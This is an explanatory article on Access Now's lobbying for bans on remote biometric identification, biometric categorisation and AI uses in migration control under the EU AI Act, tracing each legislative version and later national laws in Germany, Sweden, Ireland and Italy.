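# Access Now's campaign for biometric and migration bans in the EU AI Act

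## Who is Access Now, and what was being decided in the EU AI Act?

Access Now is an international digital rights organisation. Between 2020 and 2024 it lobbied the European Union to outlaw certain uses of artificial intelligence in public spaces, policing and migration control. It sought these bans in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. Access Now wanted a full ban on remote biometric identification (RBI) and bans on several uses of AI against migrants, refugees and asylum seekers, whom the campaign called "people on the move" whatever their legal status. RBI means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a reference database. Access Now campaigned mostly through coalitions, and many of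 the campaign's main texts have several authors.

Access Now was founded in 2009. Besides lobbying, it runs a security helpline for activists and journalists, gives grants to smaller groups and organises RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. It has registered entities in the United States, Belgium, Tunisia and Costa Rica. Three people did much of its public work on the AI Act: Fanny Hidvégi, its European policy manager; Daniel Leufer, who was hosted there as a Mozilla Foundation fellow in 2020 and later joined the staff; and Caterina Rodelli, an EU policy analyst who worked on migration. Access Now is a member of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups that coordinated the wider coalition on the Act.

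Hidvégi sat on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised on strategy before the Commission drafted the law. This gave Access Now an early chance to be heard. But *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the same expert group as a channel through which technology companies influenced the draft.

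### Why the tier mattered

The proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems into tiers by use, with different legal consequences for each. Article 5 prohibited four practices: harmful manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of certain groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with broad exceptions, live remote biometric identification by police in public places. Annex III listed high-risk systems under eight headings, including law enforcement and migration. Article 52 required only that people be told when they were dealing with a chatbot, a deepfake or a system intended to read emotions. The proposal left almost all other uses of AI alone.

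A provider (the company that develops a system) may sell a high-risk system once it meets duties on matters such as testing, human oversight and registration. For example, if legislators put AI lie detectors for asylum interviews in Annex III, the high-risk list, a border force may buy one that has the right documentation. Border forces may not use them at all if legislators put them in Article 5, which lists banned practices. Access Now (2021) objected to the transparency tier on similar grounds. Telling someone that a machine has inferred their politics from the way they walk does not address the harm, because the harm isn't caused by their not knowing.

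Moving a use to another tier later would also be hard. The proposal let the Commission add systems to Annex III, within the eight existing headings, but not to the prohibitions in Article 5, so banning another use would require a new law. That has happened once since. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices, eight of which have applied since February 2025. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, added the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. That prohibition takes effect in December 2026.

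### Who decided, and when

Only the Commission may propose an EU law of this kind. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, made up of national government ministers, each settle a position on the proposal. The three institutions then meet in trilogue, a closed negotiation over the final text, which Parliament and the Council must both approve. In Parliament, the internal market and civil liberties committees shared responsibility for the AI Act.

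| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its negotiating position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, and trilogue begins |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional deal |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives its final approval |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

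The Council was the difficult institution for a campaign about police and borders, because its member governments also run police forces and border controls. It was also the hardest to reach. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023), groups that had lobbied on the Act with the fund's money complained that the Council's decision-making was opaque and closed to civil society.

### How the campaign worked

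The call for bans is older than the proposal. In February 2020 the Commission argued in a White Paper, a discussion document ahead of legislation, that lack of trust was holding back the uptake of AI. In June, Access Now (2020) replied that the EU should put preventing harm first, and promote AI only where it had shown real benefits and respected rights. It also warned against a rigid line between high and low risk. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, whoever controls the data decides whether the processing is risky enough to need an impact assessment, and Access Now expected users of AI to exploit the same kind of discretion. It wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone developing or deploying an AI system would first have to show, through a human rights impact assessment, that the system does not violate rights.

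Access Now argued that the EU should ban a use of AI outright where mitigation was not enough and no remedy or safeguard could fix the problem. It named eight candidates for a ban, including indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public spaces, predictive policing, general scoring of citizens, and the use of AI "at national borders or in testing on marginalised groups". Read literally, the item on borders would have covered a passport gate that matches a traveller's face to a photograph. The coalition's later demands on migration were narrower and easier to write into law.

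EDRi began coordinating a broad coalition on the coming law in the same year, as Sarah Chander, who worked on AI policy there, recalled in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*. Sixty-two organisations called for limits on AI, and 116 MEPs wrote a letter in support. Reclaim Your Face, the coalition's public campaign against biometric mass surveillance, opened a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that obliges the Commission to respond if it gets a million signatures. The petition had about 43,500 signatures by 1 April 2021 and closed well short of a million.

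On that day, three weeks before the proposal, 52 organisations including Access Now wrote to Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner. In *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), they asked for an explicit prohibition in the draft. They also thanked the Commission for having agreed with the principle of a ban, so the limited ban in the proposal probably owes little to this letter.

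Access Now never opposed the Act as such. Its August 2021 submission called the proposal a workable framework in need of serious changes, and the coalition set out its own changes on 30 November 2021 in a joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). Ten groups drafted it:

- EDRi and three digital rights groups: Access Now, Bits of Freedom and epicenter.works
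- the Panoptykon Foundation and AlgorithmWatch, which work on surveillance and automated decisions
- Fair Trials, on criminal justice
- the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM)
- the European Disability Forum
- ANEC, which represents consumers in the setting of technical standards

The statement gives the number of signatories as 114. Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* (2021), published the same day, has 115, and the total later reached 123. The signatories included Amnesty International, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, the European Anti-Poverty Network and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

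The prohibitions were one of the statement's nine goals. Much of the rest concerned the bodies that use AI systems, called "users" in the proposal and "deployers" in the final Act. The proposal put most duties on providers, but the statement argued that a provider cannot foresee everything a police force or a welfare office will do with its product. It called for deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using any high-risk system and to enter each use in a public database. It also called for rights to an explanation and a remedy, and for a way to add new practices to Article 5.

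The coalition's wide membership contributed arguments as well as signatures. When technology companies claimed that emotion recognition, AI that is supposed to infer emotions or intentions from bodily data, was useful for autistic people, Access Now and EDRi asked the European Disability Forum and the European Council of Autistic People for their views. Both doubted that the technology was needed or could work. The coalition included comments from the Council of Autistic People in its position.

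A separate working group on AI and migration grew out of the main coalition. Rodelli recalled that it still met ad hoc at the end of 2021, and that some in the digital rights field resisted because they held that migration was not a digital rights issue. In January 2023, nearly 200 organisations urged the EU to use the Act to protect people on the move. On 9 February, while Parliament's committees were negotiating over Article 5, Access Now announced the website of the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which it led with EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab, a Canadian research group. The coalition later listed 14 organisations and three individual academics as members, with a core group from Access Now, EDRi, PICUM and the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice.

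Once trilogue negotiations began, the campaign had to defend what Parliament had adopted. Access Now's list of its AI Act statements includes an open letter from 22 October 2023 urging Parliament to stand firm on police, migration and national security, and one to the Council from 28 November, less than two weeks before the deal.

### Who paid for it

Private foundations paid for much of the coordination. The European AI & Society Fund, which more than 15 foundations set up, divided €1.55 million among 16 organisations in its first round, according to the King Baudouin Foundation's *Strengthening the voice of civil society in debate on AI*. Access Now, EDRi, PICUM, Panoptykon, AlgorithmWatch and ANEC all received grants, so six of the ten groups that drafted the November 2021 statement shared a funder. The fund renewed EDRi's grant in 2024 with €160,000, partly to sustain the coalition, and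 its *Grantee Database* lists a further €120,000 in January 2026 for work that includes co-leading #ProtectNotSurveil.

Access Now's *Our funding, transparency, and a pathway to sustainability* reports that 53 per cent of the organisation's wider income from 2010 to 2021 came from development agencies, 27 per cent from foundations, 17 per cent from companies and the rest from individuals and civil society. It takes no money from the US government. The grant list on its *Funding* page includes $2.4 million from Sida, the Swedish development agency, in July 2023 alone, and sums from the Danish, Dutch, Finnish and German foreign ministries. Ministers from those countries sat in the Council that Access Now was lobbying. Meta gave $600,000 in January and February 2023, most of it for the helpline, and Microsoft and Apple also gave money that year. Access Now says that it lets no donor influence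 its policy positions. Its demands on policing went against the position that the donor governments took together in the Council, which is some evidence for that claim.

### Who shaped the text?

The coalition's members were sure they had made a difference. EDRi told the fund that without the coalition "there wouldn't be any of the achievements" in Parliament's position. That position contained much of what they had asked for, including a ban on live RBI in public spaces. Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the Act through Parliament, publicly acknowledged the biometric campaigns' role. But the *Impact report* is a funder's summary of what its own grantees told it, and neither had much reason to play the results down. Others were also pushing for similar changes. The EU's data protection authorities had issued a joint opinion on the proposal in 2021, and Access Now largely endorsed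 its recommendations. Parliament's text doesn't show which of them persuaded a given MEP.

Figures on industry lobbying are firmer, though they measure access. Corporate Europe Observatory found that, in 2023, corporate interests accounted for 66 per cent of MEPs' meetings on the AI Act and 86 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put the Commission figure at 78 per cent; the first count came out before trilogue ended, so the two probably cover different parts of the year. Spending was just as lopsided. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports a count from the EU's transparency register showing that the digital industry spent €97 million on EU lobbying in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. Those sums cover the industry's lobbying on all EU files, so they cannot be compared directly with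 the €1.55 million that the fund gave its first 16 grantees.

Researchers have so far studied what lobbyists wanted more than what they achieved. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) examined the preferences of companies, NGOs and other non-state actors. All supported some form of regulation, but businesses were less concerned about the downsides of AI and favoured laxer rules.

That split between business and the other groups only partly describes the fight over biometrics and migration. Corporate Europe Observatory itself reported that the big technology companies concentrated on the rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. The French start-up Mistral AI and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha did the same through their national governments. The groups working on migration told the European AI & Society Fund that their difficulty was instead police and state security bodies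 lobbying for exemptions. Counts of meetings don't capture that pressure well, because interior ministries don't need to request meetings with the Council. On 29 November 2021, the day before the joint statement appeared, Statewatch revealed that interior ministries wanted the Act to let private companies operate RBI on behalf of the police.

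## Why did Access Now want remote biometric identification banned without exceptions, and what did it get?

The interior ministries were defending remote biometric identification (RBI), which checks everyone in view. A camera captures each face, and software converts it into a template, a set of numbers describing its features. The software compares that template with others in a database, which might be a short watchlist of suspects or a national identity register, and raises an alert if two are similar enough. Unlocking a phone with one's face is a different process, verification, which compares a person only with their own stored template. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) describes RBI as many-to-many matching, because the system scans every passer-by even when the police are looking for only one person.

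A manager at a surveillance company told a trade fair that, in a 2014 test at Rome's Olympic Stadium, facial recognition software had identified 22,000 football fans to find five targets, according to *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium* (Rijtano, 2026). A spokesperson for the company's group replied that there had been no blanket identification, and that the technology only compares people with those the authorities have flagged. Both accounts fit the same process, because the software has to examine a face to rule it out. Much of Access Now's dispute with governments was over whether that examination is itself a harm.

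Como, a small Italian city near the Swiss border, had a more modest system that makes a good test of each version of the EU ban. According to Privacy International's *How facial recognition is spreading in Italy*, six cameras covered a park by the railway station, and operators could search the faces of passers-by for anyone on a blacklist. Hundreds of migrants had been stranded in the park in 2016, and the head of the municipal police still cited the "sense of insecurity" this had caused. The chief of the state police in Como told journalists that the area had no particular crime problem.

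Italy's data protection authority ordered Como to suspend its facial recognition system in February 2020. The authority reasoned that no such system could operate unless a national law authorised it and set limits, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo's *Facial Recognition*. That May, the city installed more facial recognition cameras in other areas for future use but left them switched off. Activists from Reclaim Your Face's *Week of actions* visited Como in May 2022 while campaigning for an EU ban.

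### What Access Now objected to in the 2021 proposal

Article 5(1)(d) of the Commission's proposal prohibited the police from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces, except for three purposes:

- searching for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in an offence on the European Arrest Warrant list, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least three years

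This would have stopped Como's police from running a live blacklist search for ordinary purposes, but not from searching the previous day's recording, nor would it have stopped a supermarket from scanning its customers live.

In its August 2021 submission, Access Now kept the ban's limit to public spaces but opposed its other limits. Its replacement clause prohibited "any deployment and use of AI for an automated recognition of human features" in such spaces, for any purpose. The wording came almost entirely from the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Access Now could therefore say that the officials who enforce data protection law wanted the same ban. Those officials also wanted to ban large-scale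 remote identification online. Access Now endorsed this second ban but left it out of its own clause.

Access Now called the distinction between live and later identification "all but meaningless" for fundamental rights. Someone deciding whether to join a protest has much the same reason to stay away if the police can identify the crowd from a recording a week later. Access Now cited Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that worked only with recorded images and so fell outside the ban. The Commission considered live use worse because police may act on a match immediately, with little chance to correct a mistake. That is a reason to worry more about wrongful stops in live use, but later identification can still deter people from protesting.

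Limiting the ban to police use drew a similar objection. A security firm that scans faces in a shopping centre collects the same data from the same people as the police would, so its purpose makes little difference to the intrusion. The GDPR already prohibits most processing of biometric data in principle, so campaigners were partly asking for clarity. EDRi argued that companies and public bodies kept using the GDPR's exceptions to install such systems, leaving the authorities to pursue them afterwards.

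Access Now borrowed another argument from the joint opinion to oppose the three exceptions, which was that there would almost always be enough suspects to justify running the system continuously. In a large city, someone wanted for drug trafficking or armed robbery is probably at large on any given day, so exceptions for one suspect at a time could add up to permanent surveillance. The police would also have data protection duties to everyone they scanned, and the EDPB and EDPS noted that nobody had solved the problem of informing all those people.

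Access Now added its own argument that any exception requires equipment. If identification cameras are already on the walls, passers-by can't tell whether the police have turned them on, and will behave as though they might be on. A narrow exception could therefore deter people nearly as much as a broad one. Como had installed such cameras but wasn't using them, and because the proposal prohibited only the *use* of RBI, the city could have left them up.

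This is Access Now's best reason for refusing all exceptions, since tighter safeguards wouldn't help. But the argument depends on how people behave, and the submission cites no measurement of the effect. The argument is also weaker for mobile cameras that police set up for one operation and then take away.

The replacement clause was also too broad, because "automated recognition of human features" covers much more than identification. Read literally, it would forbid a station gate that checks a passenger's face against the photograph on their pass, or a camera that detects faces to blur them. EDRi's 2023 text was more precise, prohibiting remote identification and leaving verification to existing law.

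### Biometric categorisation

Access Now made a separate proposal on biometric categorisation, which means using data about people's bodies or behaviour to sort them into groups, such as by age or supposed ethnicity. The joint opinion called for a ban on categorising people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other protected grounds. Access Now agreed, but saw a loophole in the draft Act's definition of biometric data, which covered only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. A program that guesses gender from hair length doesn't need such data, so its maker could argue that the ban did not apply. Access Now therefore proposed extending the ban to any physiological or behavioural data used to infer traits that the data do not fully determine, including race, mental health and migration status.

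Its main target was the work of Michal Kosinski, a business school professor whose papers claimed that software could infer sexual and political orientation from photographs of faces. Access Now objected that the science was bad and that the idea attacked human dignity: "I can change my political views, but I cannot change my face." The two objections are independent. People suffer from wrong guesses if the software fails, and a government that persecutes gay people has more use for it if it works even moderately well. Access Now took the research to imply that faces determine votes, which a correlation would not show, but a ban is defensible either way.

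The final Act gives Access Now part of what it wanted. It prohibits biometric categorisation that infers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) points out that the list omits gender, gender identity, health and disability, and that police may still label or filter biometric data. The Act's definition of biometric data no longer mentions unique identification, which should close the loophole that worried Access Now.

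### The case for exceptions

The case for exceptions is clearest in an emergency, such as when someone has abducted a child and the police believe the two will pass through a particular station within the hour. Officers are already allowed to stand at the exits and compare faces with a photograph, and software could do the same at every exit at once. If the software discards each face that doesn't match, it intrudes very little on the other passengers, and the child could die if the search fails. A ban without exceptions forbids this search even if a judge approves it. Similar reasoning applies to searches for a trafficking victim whom police have traced to one district, or for a known person on the way to carry out an attack.

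Governments have continued to press police interests since the Act passed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines*, reports that 23 member states backed an Irish-led letter in January 2026 saying that the Act's guidelines should not undermine law enforcement capabilities.

Access Now doesn't really answer the single case of the abducted child, but the record of actual deployments supports its arguments about what happens once the equipment and the permission exist. From 2021 to 2025, another system at Rome's Olympic Stadium took seven photographs of each spectator whenever it was active and kept them for seven days with the person's name and seat number. If a crime occurred, an operator could compare a suspect's face with everyone's. Inspectors found in January 2025 that the system had stored the faces of the whole crowd at two ordinary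 football matches.

In March 2025 the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, told the Italian Senate that the system complied with privacy rules. Ten weeks later the data protection authority demanded its suspension for lack of an adequate legal basis, and the ministry complied the next day. The ministry still refuses to disclose how often the system identified anyone, so outsiders cannot weigh its benefits. Local newspapers in Como reported in August 2020 that the cameras there had failed to recognise faces in tests. But neither system operated under a law that limited it to emergencies, so they are weak evidence about how a properly supervised exception would work.

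EDRi says the systems piloted in London were accurate only about 19 per cent of the time. That is the share of alerts that proved correct, not the share of faces that the software judged correctly. Suppose a system wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, and police use it on a crowd of 22,000 to find five suspects. Even if it catches all five, it will also produce about 22 false alerts, so only 5 of 27 alerts, or about 19 per cent, will be correct.

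A system can therefore classify nearly every face correctly and still send officers mostly after innocent people. EDRi adds that the London systems misidentified black men especially often. Better software would reduce these errors, but it would strengthen Access Now's main objection, because a more accurate system is better at ending anonymity.

### From the proposal to Article 5(1)(h)

The Council moved away from Access Now's position. EDRi's 2023 guide says that its December 2022 text would have weakened the ban, despite dissent from Germany and reportedly Austria. In Parliament, Benifei and his fellow lead MEP, Dragoș Tudorache, left the clause largely unchanged in their draft report of April 2022, and the debate moved to the amendments.

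Parliament's final position, in June 2023, prohibited live RBI in public spaces for everyone. Biometric Update's *US state, Ireland curb police use of facial recognition* reported that police could still use facial recognition after the event to investigate serious crime, but only with a judge's approval. Even with that exception, Parliament's position was the closest any official version came to Access Now's text. The December 2023 deal dropped the full ban on live use.

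Here is how the successive versions apply to Como. "Not banned" means only that the AI Act does not ban the use, since data protection law may still forbid it.

| Version | Police search the park live | A nearby shop scans customers live | Police search recorded footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Banned, with three exceptions | Not banned | Not banned |
| Access Now, August 2021 | Banned | Banned | Banned |
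| Council, December 2022 | Banned, with wider exceptions | Not banned | Not banned |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Banned | Banned | Serious crime only, with a judge's approval |
| Final Act, 2024 | Banned, with three exceptions | Not banned | Allowed, usually with authorisation |

The final exceptions, in Article 5(1)(h), are partly tighter and partly looser than the Commission's. The third exception now covers 16 types of offence instead of 32, and the maximum sentence must be at least four years rather than three. But the first covers missing people in general, and the second includes a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of terrorism, which need not be imminent. EDRi warns that this wording allows speculative use.

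The procedure is stricter than in 2021. Police may use live RBI only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, and must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. They need authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency they may begin without it but must apply within 24 hours, whereas the 2021 text set no deadline. None of the exceptions applies unless a country passes a law to permit it, and countries may adopt stricter rules or none of the exceptions at all. (AI used exclusively for national security is outside the Act altogether.)

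On EDRi's reading, Como's police could not leave the system running in case a suspect crossed the park. They would need a particular person, a listed offence and strong grounds to expect that person there. These requirements partly answer the argument that there will always be enough suspects, if the authorising bodies are willing to refuse requests. They don't affect the cameras that Como had installed and switched off, because the final clause still prohibits only use.

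Article 26(10) treats later identification as high-risk. The police must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, according to the passage quoted in The Gist's *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat*. The Act waives this requirement for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. If someone robbed a passer-by in Como's park, officers could therefore run the robber's face through a database without requesting authorisation under this rule. They could not search the recording for people with no connection to a crime.

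Data protection law still governs private use of RBI. EDRi's 2024 guide is inconsistent on whether the Act prohibits RBI by anyone other than the police. The Act does not, because Article 5(1)(h) mentions only law enforcement. It does prohibit building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage, a practice for which Clearview AI is notorious. The 2021 proposal did not include this ban.

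### National laws since 2025

In February 2025, two days after the prohibitions took effect, the Commission published 135 pages of non-binding guidelines on them. Police may not use live facial recognition to identify a shoplifter, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, but they can seek authorisation to use it for a defined set of serious crimes. Live police use remains completely banned in any country that has not passed a law authorising it, so the campaign's task became preventing such laws or keeping them narrow.

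In 2024, EDRi expected Germany and Austria, the loudest critics of live remote biometric identification in the negotiations, to be the most open to a full national ban. Instead, in July 2026 the Bundestag approved live facial recognition by the Federal Police in cases of urgent danger to the state or an individual. When Biometric Update published *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*, the decision was not yet final because too few members had been present, and the bill still needed confirmation and the approval of the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments. In the United States, by contrast, some legislators have adopted bans or moratoriums, according to Tracol's *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (2025).

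Sweden has allowed police to use real-time facial recognition since 1 July 2026. The Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition* lists the permitted purposes: finding victims of kidnapping or trafficking, stopping a person who is about to commit a life-threatening crime, and locating people suspected or convicted of offences punishable by four years or more in prison. Police need a permit from a prosecutor or court, but in urgent cases they may request it up to 24 hours after starting. Sweden thus permits most of what the Act allows.

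Ireland has concentrated on retrospective biometric identification. Its upper house was debating a bill on this in June 2026. Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use* said the bill lacked legal clarity and could conflict with the AI Act.

Italy's change matters most for Como. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, rejected Sari Real Time, a live facial recognition system that the Interior Ministry wanted for the police. According to its *Riconoscimento facciale* (2021), the system had no legal basis and its design would amount to indiscriminate mass surveillance. A national law can provide the legal basis, but it can't fix a design that amounts to mass surveillance.

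The government's first draft of such a law, in 2026, would have converted the faces of everyone at matches, concerts and demonstrations into biometric data and kept the data for seven days. The authority objected in July that this did not comply with the AI Act. The cabinet approved a revised decree on 4 August. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) says the approval followed a warning from the EU and tensions within the governing coalition. Rijtano, citing press reports, says that under the revised version police may still photograph everyone entering a venue and keep the pictures for seven days, but may create biometric templates only after a crime. The final decree also requires checks by a prosecutor and a judge and forbids permanent biometric archives, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale*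 (2026).

The decree took effect on 30 September 2026, according to Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026). Como had to stop using its cameras in 2020 because Italy had no national law of this kind. A permanent live blacklist search in the park would still breach Article 5, but the city's decision to install cameras and wait for the law to change now looks less foolish.

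## Which uses of AI in migration did Access Now want banned, and what became of those demands?

In May 2022, Access Now published *Uses of AI in migration and border control*, a set of proposed amendments, with EDRi, PICUM, Statewatch and the Migration and Technology Monitor, which studies border technology. One of its examples is Como, which installed its cameras where stranded migrants had gathered. The groups wanted the EU to ban software that profiles individual travellers for risk, AI lie detectors, and forecasting that authorities use to stop people from moving. For most other uses of AI in migration control, they asked only for high-risk status.

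The Commission's proposal already classed lie detectors, individual risk assessments, checks on travel documents, and systems that help officials decide asylum, visa and residence applications as high-risk. The coalition wanted to add other forecasting tools, biometric identity scanners, border surveillance and tools that assess an applicant's evidence. It also wanted a recital (an explanatory passage in a law's preamble) on refugee law, and an end to the exemption in Article 83 for AI in the EU's large-scale databases. Its demands to ban remote biometric identification and biometric categorisation also applied to migration control.

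### Risk profiling

The coalition's main example of risk profiling is a "visa streaming" algorithm that the UK Home Office used to filter visa applications and suspended in 2020 after a legal challenge. According to the amendments, the Home Office itself said that the tool had "entrenched racism and bias into the visa system". The amendments cite no document for the quotation, and the suspension alone does not show that the Home Office accepted the criticism.

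The EU was planning similar profiling in the Visa Information System and in ETIAS, a travel permit for visitors who don't need a visa. *A clear and present danger* (Kilpatrick and Jones, 2022), a companion report for Statewatch, describes how it would work. Data-mining tools search past applications, statistics on overstaying and refusal of entry, national security information and reports of epidemics. The patterns they find become screening rules, which the system applies to each new applicant. It can therefore flag someone no authority has ever had reason to suspect.

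Suppose that 10 per cent of young visitors from one country overstay, compared with 2 per cent of all visitors. A rule that flags the whole group will flag nine people who leave on time for every one who doesn't, even though the statistics are correct. Officers who question the group more closely will probably refuse more of its members, and those refusals go into the data for the next set of rules.

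The coalition objected that such a system judges people by characteristics like nationality instead of their own behaviour. Deleting ethnicity from the data wouldn't solve this, because an address, a job or a level of education can stand in for it. Travellers can't see the criteria, so they can't contest them, and a wrong result may contribute to detention or deportation. The coalition concluded that no safeguard would be enough.

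The argument about discrimination also applies to the EU's visa rules, which require visas from some nationalities and not others, but the amendments leave those rules alone. The case against the software in particular therefore has to rest on secrecy and scale. A government could reply that it can test the software's criteria for bias and disclose them, which is harder to do with the hunches of individual officers. The coalition responded that people at a border have too little power to make use of transparency. That is often true, but lawyers and courts could use the disclosures on their behalf, as the British case suggests.

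### Lie detectors and emotion recognition

The EU's research programme funded iBorderCtrl, a project that tested automated interviews for people from outside the EU before they reached a land border. An avatar questioned the traveller, and software analysed the answers and the traveller's "micro-gestures" to calculate a probability that they were lying. Frontex, the EU's border agency, had supported a similar American system called AVATAR, which measured eye movements, pupil dilation and changes in the voice. The amendments quote Frontex's later view that the performance of such systems "becomes dubious due to the risk of algorithmic biases".

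For scientific evidence, the coalition relied on *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Barrett and colleagues. The review found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals. The same facial movement can also accompany several emotions. Software could therefore detect every scowl correctly and still be wrong about who was angry. A lie detector must also infer deception from emotion, and people applying for asylum have many reasons besides lying to look frightened.

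The coalition added that these systems rest on Western ideas of how a truthful person behaves, so they are likely to misread people from elsewhere. The final Act's preamble contains similar doubts, including "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, quoted in Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition*.

The loophole Access Now saw in the draft's definition of biometric data also affected emotion recognition. In its August 2021 submission, Access Now pointed out that heart rate and the skin's electrical response, both standard polygraph measurements, don't necessarily identify anyone. A conventional polygraph with AI added might therefore have escaped the rules. Access Now proposed the same remedy as for biometric categorisation, and also wanted to include systems that detect the mood of a group.

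The EU's data protection authorities also wanted to ban emotion recognition, but with exceptions for health and research. Access Now rejected the health exception but was ready to reconsider if new evidence emerged. As with biometric categorisation, such evidence would address only the scientific objection. The coalition also considered AI lie detection a threat to freedom of thought, and that threat would be greater if the technology worked.

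Kalodanis, Rizomiliotis and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *High-Risk AI Systems*, they see "significant opportunities" for AI lie detection in passenger checks, and expect AI to help make border control more secure and efficient. But a faster interview helps only if its result is accurate. Testing that at a real border would be difficult, because officials rarely find out whether a traveller they turned away was lying. The Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems are therefore a weak protection here, and the ban on lie detection has the best case of the three.

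### Forecasting

The European Asylum Support Office, now the EU Agency for Asylum, explored a tool that would use machine learning to predict pressure on national asylum systems. A feasibility study proposed training it on data from past migration, events at the EU's borders, the outcomes of asylum claims and social media. Such a forecast could serve a humanitarian purpose. For example, an agency that expects 5,000 people to reach the Greek islands next month can have beds, doctors and interpreters ready.

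A coastguard can use the same forecast to intercept migrants' boats, and the coalition wanted to ban this use. Its proposed clause prohibited predictive systems meant to interdict, curtail or prevent migration. It argued that such systems undermine the right to seek asylum and the principle of non-refoulement, which forbids returning people to a place where they face persecution or torture. In December 2022 an open letter, Access Now's *Joint statement*, added that non-EU countries "enlisted as gatekeepers of Europe's borders" often stop the migrants.

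Such a ban would be hard to enforce. One agency may produce a forecast for reception planning and share it with another that plans patrols, and neither is likely to describe its purpose as preventing people from claiming asylum. The clause also went beyond its legal basis. Refugee law limits what a state may do to the people it stops, but leaves it free to patrol its borders, including against smugglers. Likewise, under the Screening Regulation, part of the set of EU laws adopted in 2024 as the Migration Pact, border control should help to reduce illegal migration, combat smuggling and trafficking, and prevent threats to security and public health, while respecting non-refoulement (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2024/1356*, 2024).

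The coalition's complaint about the data was stronger. In 2019, the European Data Protection Supervisor had told the asylum agency that its social media monitoring subjected people to extra surveillance merely because they were, or might become, migrants. This objection is to collecting the data, so it applies even if the agency uses the forecast only to order beds.

### Uses the coalition would have allowed

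The coalition accepted regulation for other systems. It wanted legal obligations for handheld biometric scanners because officers choose whom to scan. A study by two British campaign groups, working with Queen Mary University of London, found that police scanned Arabic people at 48 times the rate of white northern Europeans. Accuracy tests would not reveal this disparity, since the scanners may have read every fingerprint correctly. It would show up only if the police had to assess how they used the scanners.

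Border surveillance included drones, camera towers and FOLDOUT, a research project on detecting people through forest foliage. The coalition feared that such systems help border forces carry out pushbacks, forcing people back without examining their claims, and drive others onto more dangerous routes. A drone can also help save people by spotting a sinking boat, which is a good reason to regulate these systems according to how they are used. Access Now itself asked only for them to be classified as high-risk.

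Evidence tools can affect a claim more directly. In 2017 Germany's asylum office introduced software that uses a two-minute recording of an applicant describing a picture to calculate how closely their speech matches a dialect. The office also searches the phones of applicants who have no valid passport, to check where they come from. In June 2021 a Berlin court ruled that it had unlawfully searched an Afghan asylum seeker's phone. The amendments treat the dialect software inconsistently, first as an example of biometric categorisation to be banned and later as an evidence tool to be classed as high-risk.

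### What Parliament adopted and trilogue removed

The December 2022 letter listed 165 organisations, a few of them twice, and 30 individuals. It kept the demands for bans on profiling and preventive forecasting, widened the proposed ban on lie detectors to cover all emotion recognition, and called for a ban on remote biometric identification at borders and around detention centres. It also repeated the coalition's call for fundamental rights assessments and asked that authorities publish them.

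Parliament's lead MEPs left emotion recognition out of the prohibitions in their April 2022 draft, an omission Access Now criticised at the time in *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act*. In June 2023, the full Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in border management, law enforcement, workplaces and education, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

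But Parliament adopted none of the bans written specifically for migration. In Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament*, Caterina Rodelli accused Parliament of drawing "a thick line between the haves and the have nots". MEPs were willing to ban a technology at the border when they were also banning it in offices and schools, but not for the sake of migrants alone.

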